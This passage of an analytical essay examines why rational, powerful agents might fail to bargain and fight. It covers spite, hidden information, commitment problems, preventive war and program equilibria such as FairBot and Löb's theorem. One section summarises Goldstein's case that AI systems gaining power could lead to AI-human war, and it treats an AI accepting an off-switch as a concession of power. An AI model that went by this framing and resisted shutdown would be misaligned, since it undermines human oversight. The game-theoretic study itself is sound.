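4. They are in an inefficient equilibrium although an efficient one is available.
5. Each is trying to reach an efficient outcome, but they aim at different ones and miscoordinate.
6. Some agent gives up on cooperation because it fears that the other will punish cooperators.

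Clifton argues informally that nothing is missing by considering two cases. In the first, the agents are in a Nash equilibrium. If the game also has an efficient equilibrium, they are in the wrong one. If it has none, and nobody has private information, a theorem published by Kalai and colleagues in 2010 narrows down the possible reasons. Agents that can make promises conditional on each other's promises, and can randomise together, can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So the agents must be unable to make such promises or unable to randomise together.

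In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) prove that, under certain conditions, agents with private information still have an efficient equilibrium if they can also disclose what they know on condition that the other side reciprocates. Clifton concludes that if agents with private information have no efficient equilibrium, it must be because they can't disclose what they know in this way.

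Agents that are rational in this sense may also not be in equilibrium, because rationality only requires an agent to act well on its beliefs, and its beliefs about the other agent may be wrong. For example, two drivers heading straight at each other may both drive on because each is confident enough that the other will swerve. In each efficient equilibrium, one driver swerves and the other drives on, so their choices belong to different equilibria. The only remaining possibility is that some agent chooses a strategy that belongs to no efficient equilibrium.

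Clifton admits that two entries on the list are far-fetched. One is the inefficient equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each settles for a hare because it expects the other to do the same. Agents that can predict each other well enough to be in equilibrium could presumably agree to hunt the stag. The other is the fear of punishment. Suppose each side in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other's and can also inflict something worse than mutual grabbing. A might submit a program that always grabs, instead of one that shares with sharers, because it suspects that B's program would punish the fair program but only grab from the selfish one. The definition of rationality doesn't rule this out, though it is hard to see why A would suspect it.

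Indivisible prizes are a less settled case. Clifton lists them as a cause of costly conflict, but says in a footnote that a rational war over one is not inefficient for those who fight it. This is hard to reconcile with a test applied after the fact, because if A wins the star in a war, both sides would have preferred that A get it without fighting.

The division into cases looks sound, since each step is a question with only two answers. But both theorems prove only that an efficient equilibrium exists, and there may be many. In *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, a poster on the same taxonomy, DiGiovanni and Clifton say that conditional promises and disclosure can deal with private information and the inability to commit, but not with miscoordination. In the first example, A might insist on 0.7 while B refuses to let it have more than 0.55, and the two may end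 up fighting even though both figures are inside the range. The list also doesn't show how often any of these failures would happen.

### When fighting is not a cost

Fearon's result excludes agents that enjoy fighting for its own sake, and the most plausible of these are spiteful. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. The desire may be directed at everyone, at a particular group, or only at those who have wronged the agent. Punishing a thief purely to deter other thieves isn't spite. Spite makes war more attractive because the other side's losses partly make up for the agent's own, and because victory brings the added pleasure of leaving the loser with less.

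Even a little spite narrows the bargaining range. In the earlier example, where *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.15, the range shrinks if each agent subtracts 0.2 of the other's payoff from its own.

- Fighting is now worth 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45 to A. A share *x* is worth *x* − 0.2(1 − *x*) = 1.2*x* − 0.2, which is more than 0.45 only if *x* is above 0.542.
- Fighting is worth 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.15 to B. Conceding *x* leaves B with (1 − *x*) − 0.2*x* = 1 − 1.2*x*, which is more than 0.15 only if *x* is below 0.708.

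The range has lost a third of its width. Heavier spite does more damage:

| Weight each puts on the other's payoff | Shares for A that beat fighting for both | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 to 0.750 | 0.250 |
| −0.2 | 0.542 to 0.708 | 0.167 |
| −0.5 | 0.583 to 0.667 | 0.083 |
| −1 | 0.625 only | 0 |

If each agent gives the other's share a weight of −1, each cares only about the difference between their shares, so the game is zero-sum. If only A is spiteful, some division is still better for both than fighting, however much A hates B, as long as A also cares about its own share. In general, if the weights are −*s* and −*t*, such a division exists whenever *s* × *t* is less than 1.

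Spite also complicates the reply about lotteries. If A's weight is below −0.67, A will refuse a lottery with the same odds as the war, because it values B's losses from fighting more than it minds its own. B would have to offer A better odds.

Mild spite therefore still allows peace but leaves less room for error. An offer 0.1 away from the middle of the range is still acceptable if the range is 0.25 wide, but not if it is 0.083 wide. Spite can also improve an agent's bargaining position. If only A is spiteful, with a weight of −0.2, its minimum rises from 0.5 to 0.542 while B's limit stays at 0.75. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that making an AI visibly less spiteful might lead opponents to offer it worse terms, though they expect the effect to be fairly small. The same advantage might allow spite to evolve.

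Clifton also describes agents that never forgive, which would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept less than their preferred settlement. If A will accept no share below 0.7 and B none below 0.45, they will fight, because no division is better for both than fighting. This is the true deadlock that Fearon said rational states don't face, and it arises because punishing no longer leaves the punisher worse off. Greater intelligence wouldn't prevent the fight, since neither agent is making a mistake.

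Human behaviour gives some support to Clifton's view that such extreme preferences are unlikely. Macé and colleagues report that people rarely want to inflict large harms on others unconditionally. But vengefulness is very common. They cite a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found that people taking revenge don't seem to be thinking about deterrence and sometimes take it in ways that wouldn't deter anyone.

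## Hidden information and the limits of predicting an equal

Two opponents can both know that a bargaining range exists without knowing where it lies. An agent unsure of its opponent's strength may then do best to demand a lot and accept some risk of war.

Suppose A makes one final demand for a share of a prize worth 1. B either concedes that share or fights, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A would win a war with probability 0.8 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong. B knows its own strength, but A knows only that the two are equally likely. A weak B expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from war, so it will concede up to 0.9. A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it will concede no more than 0.5.

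| A's demand | If B is weak | If B is strong | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B concedes, A gets 0.5 | B concedes, A gets 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | B concedes, A gets 0.9 | War, worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A | 0.6 |

Demands between 0.5 and 0.9 are worse for A than 0.9, because a strong B would still fight and a weak B would give up less. So A demands 0.9 and accepts a one-in-two risk of war. A more intelligent A with the same information would make the same demand. But war with a strong B leaves both sides worse off than a peaceful split of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, since they expect only 0.3 and 0.5 from fighting.

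*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the general condition for this gamble. Let *s* and *w* be the chances that a strong B and a weak B would win, and let *a* and *b* be the damage that fighting would do to A and B. A gambles if its probability that B is strong is below (*s* − *w*)/(*s* − *w* + *a* + *b*). Here the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If the damage to each side fell to 0.01, the threshold would rise to about 0.95, so A would make the high demand even if it were 90% sure that B would fight. At even odds, A stops gambling only when the damage exceeds 0.2 each. Power that makes war less destructive therefore makes this kind of war more likely.

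B can't prevent the war just by announcing that it is strong. A weak B would make the same announcement, because passing for strong would let it keep 0.5 instead of 0.1. Lowering A's demand after a refusal wouldn't help either, because a weak B that expected this would also refuse.

### What no bargaining procedure can do

If a referee imposed an even split, there would be no war, and A would get 0.5, the same as its average payoff from fighting an opponent of unknown strength. But such a split doesn't always exist. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves this for a seller who owns a single object and a buyer who may or may not value it more.

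They assume that each trader knows its own valuation but only the odds of the other's. The two valuations are independent, and each could fall anywhere within some range, with the two ranges overlapping. The theorem rules out any procedure that meets all of these conditions:

- The object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part, whatever its valuation.
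- Neither trader gains by acting as if it had a different valuation.
- No outsider pays a subsidy.

The theorem applies even to bargainers who would lie, although its third condition seems to require honesty. Any equilibrium of any bargaining game has the same results as some procedure in which both traders report honestly to a broker, who then makes the moves each would have made in the original game. The theorem therefore covers haggling, sealed bids and any other method two perfectly rational traders could devise.

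For example, suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each trader writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe an equilibrium, found by Chatterjee and Samuelson, in which both shade their prices. A seller with valuation *v* asks for 2*v*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with valuation *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the seller values the object at 0.4 and the buyer at 0.6, the seller asks for 0.52 and the buyer offers 0.48, so they miss a trade worth 0.2 to them jointly. They trade only when the buyer's valuation is higher by at least 1/4, yet no voluntary procedure gives them larger gains on average. They miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile deals, but these are the deals with the least to gain, so they still get about 84% of the possible gains.

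The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem has exceptions. If the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with even odds for each, a fixed price of 2 achieves every worthwhile trade. The textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* mentions later work showing that efficient trade may be possible when the traders can vary the quantity, and that it matters how information is distributed between them. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that private information prevents at most half of the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's valuation.

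War also differs from trade in that B's strength affects what fighting is worth to A, whereas the buyer's valuation doesn't affect what the object is worth to the seller. The theorem therefore applies more naturally to secrets about how badly each side wants a prize than to secrets about strength. Still, it shows that bargainers can miss worthwhile deals however clever they are, since its traders are perfectly rational but can't prove their valuations.

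### Proof instead of talk

Capable agents might be able to prove how strong they are. If B can open its arsenal to inspection, A may take a refusal as a sign of weakness. Suppose there are ten grades of strength. The strongest B discloses, because A would otherwise treat it as average. A then takes silence to mean grade nine or lower, so a B of grade nine discloses too, and so on down to the weakest, which gains nothing by disclosing. Economists call this **unravelling**. Where it works, A learns B's strength even if B would rather hide it, and no longer has to gamble on a high demand.

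Unravelling requires A to know that B can disclose, since otherwise B's silence might mean only that it has no proof. Disclosure must also take few resources, and B must not suffer from what A learns. In the first example, a strong B gets 0.5 whether it fights or proves its strength, because an informed A will demand exactly as much as B will concede. So B gains nothing by disclosing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses such cases, in which a party that learns the facts uses them to leave the other with the least it will accept. Under its assumptions, the discloser can do as well in some equilibrium as if it had committed in advance to a rule about what to reveal. In other equilibria it does worse than if it had no evidence.

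DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which disclosure harms B. B has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its army will also learn which. Suppose a sneak attack on the right place gains A 0.1 and costs B 0.2, while an attack on the wrong place costs A 0.15. Without an inspection, A has even odds of choosing the right place and would lose 0.025 on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection it would, leaving a strong B with 0.3 instead of 0.5. B therefore stays silent even when it is strong. A can infer nothing from the silence, and the one-in-two risk of war returns.

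If B could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, ordinary unravelling would be enough. The difficulty is that a single inspection reveals both. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect a similar problem for AI agents that can prove something only by sharing their source code, or all the parameters of a neural network that has no cleanly separate parts.

The remedy is conditional disclosure, in which each agent delegates its decisions to a device that can examine the other's device before revealing anything. B's device opens B's records only if A's device commits A not to exploit any weak point they reveal, and to take, say, 0.85 from a weak B and 0.45 from a strong one. A then averages 0.65 instead of 0.6, while a weak B keeps 0.15 instead of 0.1 and a strong B keeps 0.55 instead of 0.5. Both agents gain, whether B is weak or strong, because they divide what war would have destroyed.

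If one agent submits a different device, its opponent reveals nothing to it and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an efficient equilibrium exists, and that equilibrium depends on this threat. The same threat can support any other feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could expect while being punished. A weak B would still like A to treat it as strong, but A's device responds to B's true strength, not B's report. This removes the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite found, which depends on neither trader being able to verify the other's report.

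The theorem assumes the devices exist, but building them would be hard. An agent has to show that the code it shared controls its behaviour, while keeping its opponent from reading its secrets in that code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they can inspect each other fully. If either copy tries to send out anything the devices have not agreed to disclose, the box deletes its contents. Both sides would still need to trust the box, and agents trained separately by different developers may not understand each other's devices.

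Some facts also have no short proof. A can count B's ships, but the quality of B's war plan may depend on how millions of parts interact. J. Storrs Hall notes in the Foresight Institute's *Visualizing the Cosmic All* that one generally can't predict what a program will do without running it. To check such a plan, A might have to repeat most of B's calculations, which could take as much computation as B's original work. A summary would take less work to examine, but A would have to trust B that it was accurate.

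Better inspection doesn't necessarily bring more openness if concealment improves too. If B hides a weapon in one of *n* places and A can search *k* of them, A finds it with probability *k*/*n*. A thousandfold increase in both numbers leaves that probability unchanged. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study another kind of concealment, in which a sender publicly commits to one test, then secretly runs more and shows only the results it likes. If the sender could benefit from this selection, and the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra tests it can run, the sender does worse in every equilibrium than it could by committing to the public test alone. For example, if A suspects that B could have staged a thousand secret exercises, A has good reason to discount the impressive one that B shows. So being able to test in secret can make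 an agent less credible, even if it never does so.

### Two equals trying to predict each other

A would have less need to inspect B if it could predict B's behaviour. A far more powerful agent might do this by simulating B, but Hall argues that an equal can't. He imagines a game between two identical chess computers that each look ten turns ahead. After White moves, Black looks ten turns ahead from the new position, one turn further than White looked. It may find a danger there and make a reply that White didn't expect. On the next turn White has the same advantage over Black. Hall concludes that the closer a rival comes to your own processing power, the more likely it is to surprise you.

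The argument assumes that neither machine can search the game to its end. If both could, they would agree on the value of every position, and neither would learn anything from the extra ply. Arbitrarily powerful agents might be able to search some games to the end, but probably not a contest in which they can also build larger computers.

Simulation also fails when both sides try it. To predict B, A runs a copy of B, which runs a copy of A, which runs another copy of B, and so on, so none of them ever finishes. Faster hardware only adds copies sooner. No other general method can work out what any given program will output, either. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that a program could use such a method to look up its own output and return the opposite, which is a contradiction.

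In some games an agent wants to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, A and B each choose heads or tails, and A wins if the two choices match. If B chooses heads with probability *q*, A wins with probability *q* by choosing heads and 1 − *q* by choosing tails. At *q* = ½, A wins half the time whatever it chooses, and extra computation gives it no edge. The same is true for B if A also chooses heads with probability ½. Each can know the other's strategy perfectly and still be unable to predict its next move. This protection depends on real randomness, since a powerful opponent might work out the rule behind a list of numbers that only looks random.

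If players don't know each other's tastes, it can be impossible for them to predict even the odds of each other's moves. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) replaces the money in matching pennies with snacks. A wins an ice cream cone for two heads and a milkshake for two tails, while B wins a coke or a bag of chips when the coins differ. Suppose B has alternated between heads and tails for ten rounds, ending on heads. A predicts tails and plays tails to match, but if B is good at prediction, it will foresee this and play heads. Both forecasts can be accurate only if at least one player intends to randomise. A strictly rational player randomises only when its two options are worth exactly the same to it, and there is zero probability that its tastes will balance so precisely, so at least one player forecasts badly in every round.

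That argument covers players who think only about the current round, but Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead. They start from two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to use all of their actions some of the time. They then change each payoff by a small random amount that only the player who receives that payoff knows. If the players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's past actions, then for almost all payoffs, at least one player is certain never to learn to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. No learning method avoids this, though an outside observer might find the players' average behaviour quite regular. The result doesn't apply to agents that can show each other their payoffs, as conditional disclosure might allow.

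*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) derives limits that hold whatever the laws of physics are. It treats any physical system that observes, predicts or remembers as an "inference device". *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) proves that every such device has some question it can't reliably answer, even in a finite universe and even if the device is more powerful than any ordinary computer. For example, a device that must reply yes or no can't correctly say whether it is about to reply no, because either reply would be wrong. Wolpert also proves that no universe can contain two "strong" inference devices, his counterpart of universal computers, which are computers that can run any program. So two equals can't both have that much predictive power. But a device can fail at some questions and still answer those that matter for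 a settlement, such as who would probably win a war.

Game theorists have known since 1993 that players in a repeated game come close to equilibrium if they update their beliefs rationally and each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. This second condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to guarantee because an agent's best strategy is usually more complicated than any strategy it considers for its opponent. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a set of strategies that avoids this difficulty. The set contains every strategy that a computer can carry out, along with the best replies of agents that reason about the whole set.

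The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even when the program itself consults the oracle. To avoid contradiction, the oracle can answer at random in borderline cases. Suppose a program uses the oracle to find out which of 0 and 1 it is more likely to output, then outputs the other. The oracle gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 0 and 1 equally often, and neither answer is false.

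With such an oracle, agents that know the game can each have a strategy that is optimal given everyone else's, but agents that have to learn the game as they play may do badly forever. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, two agents play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. One repeats heads, heads, tails. The other always plays heads and loses two rounds out of three. It never tries tails, because its initial beliefs imply that any change would probably forfeit all future reward. Thompson sampling avoids this problem by making agents explore. Each agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it seems, and acts as if it were true. Leike and colleagues prove that, if all agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing nearly its best reply approaches one in any computable environment.

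Foster and Young's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that every choice is exactly optimal given the player's forecast, whereas a Thompson sampler sometimes acts on a hypothesis to which it assigns low probability. Mutual prediction between equals is therefore coherent, but it may not be practical. No program can compute a reflective oracle outright. A program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answers, but nobody can tell when it has settled, and a physical agent might have to decide about war long before then.

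*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the solution to any computable game in which players move in sequence, whether or not they know its rules. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour, which Hall had thought impossible for an agent that acts intelligently.

### Ignorance that both sides share

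Good prediction doesn't guarantee cooperation, even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, two learning agents either cooperate forever or eventually stop cooperating and never resume, even though each then predicts the other correctly.

Poor prediction doesn't guarantee war either. If, in the example of A's final demand, B doesn't know its own strength, both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4. B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from war, so it will concede up to 0.7. A demands 0.7, which is better than the 0.5 it expects from fighting, and B accepts. B has lost information and A has gained none, yet the risk of war is gone. In the original example, that risk came from B knowing something that A didn't know and that B could not or would not prove.

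If two equal machines are equally unable to foresee how a war would go, they can reach a settlement based on the odds. Foster and Young's main theorem is consistent with this, because in a nearly zero-sum game one player's bad forecast is mostly the other's gain. Unpredictability does more damage when both sides need to coordinate, for instance when neither can foresee how large a share the other will insist on.

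Computation can also create private information. If B spends a year simulating the war while A builds ships, B will have a better estimate of the odds than A, even if they started with the same facts. B could share its calculations, but A would need time and computing power to check them, and sharing them might expose B's plans. Two equals that go on computing in secret could therefore keep giving each other new reasons to risk war.

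## Whether powerful agents can bind themselves to an agreement

Suppose A and B talk first in the prisoner's dilemma over the star, and each promises to share. The promises don't change the payoffs, so grabbing is still better for each agent whatever the other does. Both break their promises, even though neither has a secret and each would be better off if both kept them.

A fine of 1.5 for grabbing would make sharing the better choice for both A and B. Grabbing would then be worth 1.5 against a sharer and −0.5 against another grabber, compared with 2 and 0 for sharing. People rely on courts to impose such fines. Two agents with no authority above them have no court, and if A has to collect the fine from B by force, they are fighting again. The prospect of future dealings can sometimes replace a court, because an agent that grabs now may lose the other's cooperation later. This works less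 well if one side can permanently eliminate the other in a single fight, or if one side will soon be much stronger.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

Suppose A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year. A would win a war this year with probability 0.9, but B is growing, so A's chance next year will be only 0.3. A war this year decides who gets both prizes, and each side loses 0.2 by fighting it. A war next year decides only the second prize, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting it. Both agents know all of this.

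- War this year is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 to A and 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 0 to B.
- War next year is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to B, so B will not accept less than 0.6 of the second prize. That leaves at most 0.4 for A.
- Even if B gives up the whole of this year's prize, peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to A.

So A attacks now, which political scientists call a preventive war. Yet both would prefer a binding agreement that gave A all of this year's prize and 0.7 of next year's, for a total of 1.7, and left B with 0.3. But next year B could keep 0.3 by honouring the agreement or expect 0.6 by fighting. B may be sincere when it promises, but A can work out that B will prefer to fight. Because B can't bind itself, it gets 0 instead of 0.3.

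Powell gives a general condition for such failures when two sides divide a stream of benefits, can't commit to future divisions, and can each use force to secure an expected share at some loss. Bargaining breaks down if, from one period to the next, the rising side's payoff from fighting grows by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could get by fighting now. In the example, B's payoff from fighting rises from 0 to 0.6, and the surplus is 2 − 1.6 − 0 = 0.4. If A's chance fell only to 0.6, B's payoff would rise to 0.3, and B could concede enough to keep A from fighting. The speed of the shift also matters, since a slow shift may leave enough surplus in each period to compensate the declining side.

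Powell also works out a case in which bargaining goes on indefinitely and the odds of winning a war shift only once, right after the first round. If both sides care enough about the future, war follows whenever the declining side's chance of winning drops by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. That threshold is about 11 percentage points for *d* = 0.1 and about one point for *d* = 0.01. Agents that could fight with very little waste would therefore have reason to fight over small shifts in the odds.

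The same mechanism can operate when the prize is itself a source of power. Powell's examples include the Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis. A star that supplies material for warships would be a similar case, because each concession would strengthen the side that received it and support its next demand.

An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose two agents want a prize worth 1, whoever attacks first wins it with probability 0.7, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Each agent can then expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, and no division of the prize gives both of them that much. If each is equally likely to strike first, each can expect only 0.4 from war, so an even split would be better for both. But neither can rely on the other to keep to the split, because each would expect to gain by attacking first.

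In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the argument to people and AI systems with conflicting goals and roughly human power. People would be in A's position. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to keep gaining power relative to people: more data and computing power improve the systems fairly predictably, some abilities appear suddenly, and systems that help to improve AI could speed up their own growth. He thinks sudden jumps are especially dangerous, and cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational agents may be able to bargain through a gradual shift.

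Some obvious subjects for a treaty would make matters worse because they would transfer power. People would give up a little power by letting AI systems improve themselves a little, and AI systems would give up some by accepting an off-switch. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI abilities, which would slow the shift in power.

Goldstein also fears that such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies have limited wars by stopping at conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, but AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory that could be spared in return. He treats this as another commitment problem, but with the payoffs he assigns, the difficulty seems to be finding an agreement on limits rather than keeping it. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war, and a side that escalates alone gets 0.3, so neither would want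 to break the agreement.

The argument about shifting power is strongest for agents that are still growing. Once two agents reach the physical limits of technology, one can overtake the other only by gaining resources. Preventive war is therefore mainly a danger on the way to arbitrary power, a stage that every arbitrarily powerful agent must first go through. A contest over the last large stock of resources might give them a reason for preventive war again.

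### Programs that can read each other

In a **program game**, A and B submit programs instead of choosing their actions directly. Each program reads the other and then shares or grabs. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a set of programs a "program equilibrium" if no player gains by switching alone. One example is a pair of CliqueBots. CliqueBot shares if the other program is identical to itself, character for character, and grabs otherwise. If A and B both submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If B switches to any other program, A's CliqueBot grabs and B gets at most 1.

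So two agents can share in a single prisoner's dilemma without a court or a later round in which to retaliate. This works because B can't switch to a grabbing program without changing what A's program does, whereas in the original game B's choice had no effect on A's.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's general theorem. Programs can reach in equilibrium any payoffs that the players could produce by acting independently, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the game over the star, that minimum is 1. Commitment devices need not be software. Kalai and colleagues' 2010 theorem on conditional promises covers commitment devices in general, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives company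 bylaws and constitutions as examples. Both theorems allow many agreements, and choosing among them is a separate problem.

CliqueBot is brittle. If A writes it with one extra space, the two programs no longer match, and both grab. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues expect a world of such programs to resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". They study a more flexible program, **FairBot**, which shares if it can prove that its opponent will share, and otherwise grabs. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about what a program does and about what PA itself can prove.

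FairBot shares only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the other program shares. If everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, FairBot therefore never shares with a program that grabs from it. The outcome between two FairBots is harder to see, because each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Mutual sharing and mutual grabbing both look consistent.

**Löb's theorem**, from 1955, is that for any sentence *S*, if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if *S* is provable in PA, then *S*", then PA proves *S*. This is surprising because it seems PA should prove "if *S* is provable in PA, then *S*" for every sentence *S*, even those it can't prove.

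*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains how Löb's theorem is connected to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system like PA can't prove its own consistency. The statement "if 0 = 1 is provable in PA, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to PA never proving 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA could prove this statement, it would also prove 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent.

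For the FairBot proof, let *P* be the sentence "A's FairBot shares with B's", and let *Q* be "B's FairBot shares with A's".

1. A's program shares if *Q* is provable. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves "if *Q* is provable, then *P*". In the same way it proves "if *P* is provable, then *Q*".
2. It follows that if *P* and *Q* are both provable, then *P* and *Q* are both true.
3. A proof of "*P* and *Q*" yields a proof of each. So if "*P* and *Q*" is provable, then *P* is provable and *Q* is provable.
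4. Steps 2 and 3 give "if '*P* and *Q*' is provable, then *P* and *Q*", and PA can prove this too.
5. That is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "*P* and *Q*" as the sentence *S*. So PA proves "*P* and *Q*".
6. Each program can therefore find the proof it needs, and both share.

The same reasoning can't show that both grab, because neither program acts on a proof that the other will grab. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues from the same proof that the pair is also an equilibrium. If B switches to a program that grabs, A's FairBot finds no proof that B will share, so it grabs too, and B gets 1 instead of 2.

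Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. According to Barasz and colleagues, they can also cooperate when their axioms contradict each other, as long as both sets of axioms include enough shared arithmetic for the proof.

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a FairBot that examines only proofs up to a fixed length. Critch proves that two of these FairBots share if the limit is high enough. If it is too low, they search until they reach it and then grab. Nobody knows how high the limit has to be for a standard proof system, and Levine lists this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have since verified the cooperation result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

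### What Gödel and Löb rule out

A sceptic might argue that these theorems make trust between equals impossible. PA can't prove its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem it can't prove "if *S* is provable, then *S*" unless it can prove *S*. An agent that reasons with PA therefore can't certify its own reasoning in general, and it seems no more able to certify an opponent that reasons the same way.

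But a FairBot only needs to prove what its opponent's program will do in one game, not certify the opponent's reasoning in general. Löb's theorem makes this proof possible.

The theorems do prevent FairBot from recognising some willing partners. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of agents called WaitFairBot, the simplest of which shares if PA is consistent and proves that its opponent shares. Assuming that PA is consistent, this agent shares with an unconditional sharer, just as FairBot does. But to share with it, FairBot would have to prove that WaitFairBot shares, which would also prove that PA is consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules that out. Both agents therefore grab and get 1 each instead of 2, even though they differ only by a condition that is true.

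Duclaux and colleagues found a more lopsided failure with CupodBot, which shares unless it finds a proof that its opponent grabs. Although this rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, FairBot grabs and CupodBot shares whenever the two have the same limit on proof length, whatever that limit is. The proof relies on a symmetry between the programs. Swapping "share" and "grab" throughout FairBot's code produces CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof about one pairing into an equally long proof about its mirror image. So when the two programs meet, they must take opposite actions. FairBot never shares with a grabber, so it must be the one that grabs. CupodBot does share, but FairBot has no proof of this within its limit. Two CupodBots both grab if the limit is long enough, because by the mirror image of Löb's argument, each finds a proof that the other grabs.

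Proving that another program's search fails is hard in general. Duclaux and colleagues show that a program can't always prove, within a given length, that a search of the same length finds nothing. FairBot's behavior in some pairings depends on an unsolved question about how long such proofs must be.

Extra computing power would not remove all of these obstacles, since the result for FairBot and CupodBot holds at every limit. But agents that want to cooperate can choose what kind of program to submit. If B submits a program whose good behaviour is easy to prove, it doesn't matter that A wouldn't understand many of the other programs B might have written.

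### Running the other program

A large neural network may be too opaque for anyone to prove much about what it will do, but A can still run it. If two agents simulate each other, the result is an endless chain of copies. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program in 2019 that avoids this. It shares at once with a small probability ε, and otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's move. When two such programs meet, one of the nested copies eventually shares without simulating anything, and every copy above it then shares too. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains about 20 copies on average.

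This makes the program slightly exploitable, because it shares one time in twenty even with an opponent that always grabs. That opponent gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 on average, which is still much less than the 2 it could get by sharing.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and each of those simulates two more. If ε is small, the simulations can multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to determine how many levels of simulation to run, and passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates. Those programs run fewer levels, so the process has to end.

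Several levels also let a player find out who grabbed first. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, all three players get 6 if everyone cooperates. Player 2 can get 8 by grabbing if only one of the others retaliates, but only 5 if both do. Player 1 therefore has to punish the right player. If it saw only a single simulation of player 2 grabbing, it couldn't tell whether player 2 had grabbed first or was punishing player 3.

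Programs of this kind that share a list of random numbers can reach every feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than its guaranteed minimum. Cooper and colleagues prove that without such a list, the programs can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Agents with a common source of randomness can therefore make kinds of agreement that faster computers alone wouldn't make possible.

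### Replacing two agents with one

In the example of preventive war, B could submit a program that gives A 0.7 of next year's prize if A doesn't attack this year. A's program could read B's program and decide not to attack. But if B can install a different program next year, when it is stronger, A has learned only what B's current program would do. Program games assume that each player's program stays in control until the game ends. An agreement that has to outlast a change in power needs something to keep those programs in control.

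A **merger**, also called a value handshake, replaces both agents with a single successor that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals. One proposed procedure goes like this:

1. A and B negotiate the successor's design.
2. They build it together in a place that both can watch.
3. They hand over their ships, factories and computers a little at a time.
4. They shut themselves down, and the successor carries on.

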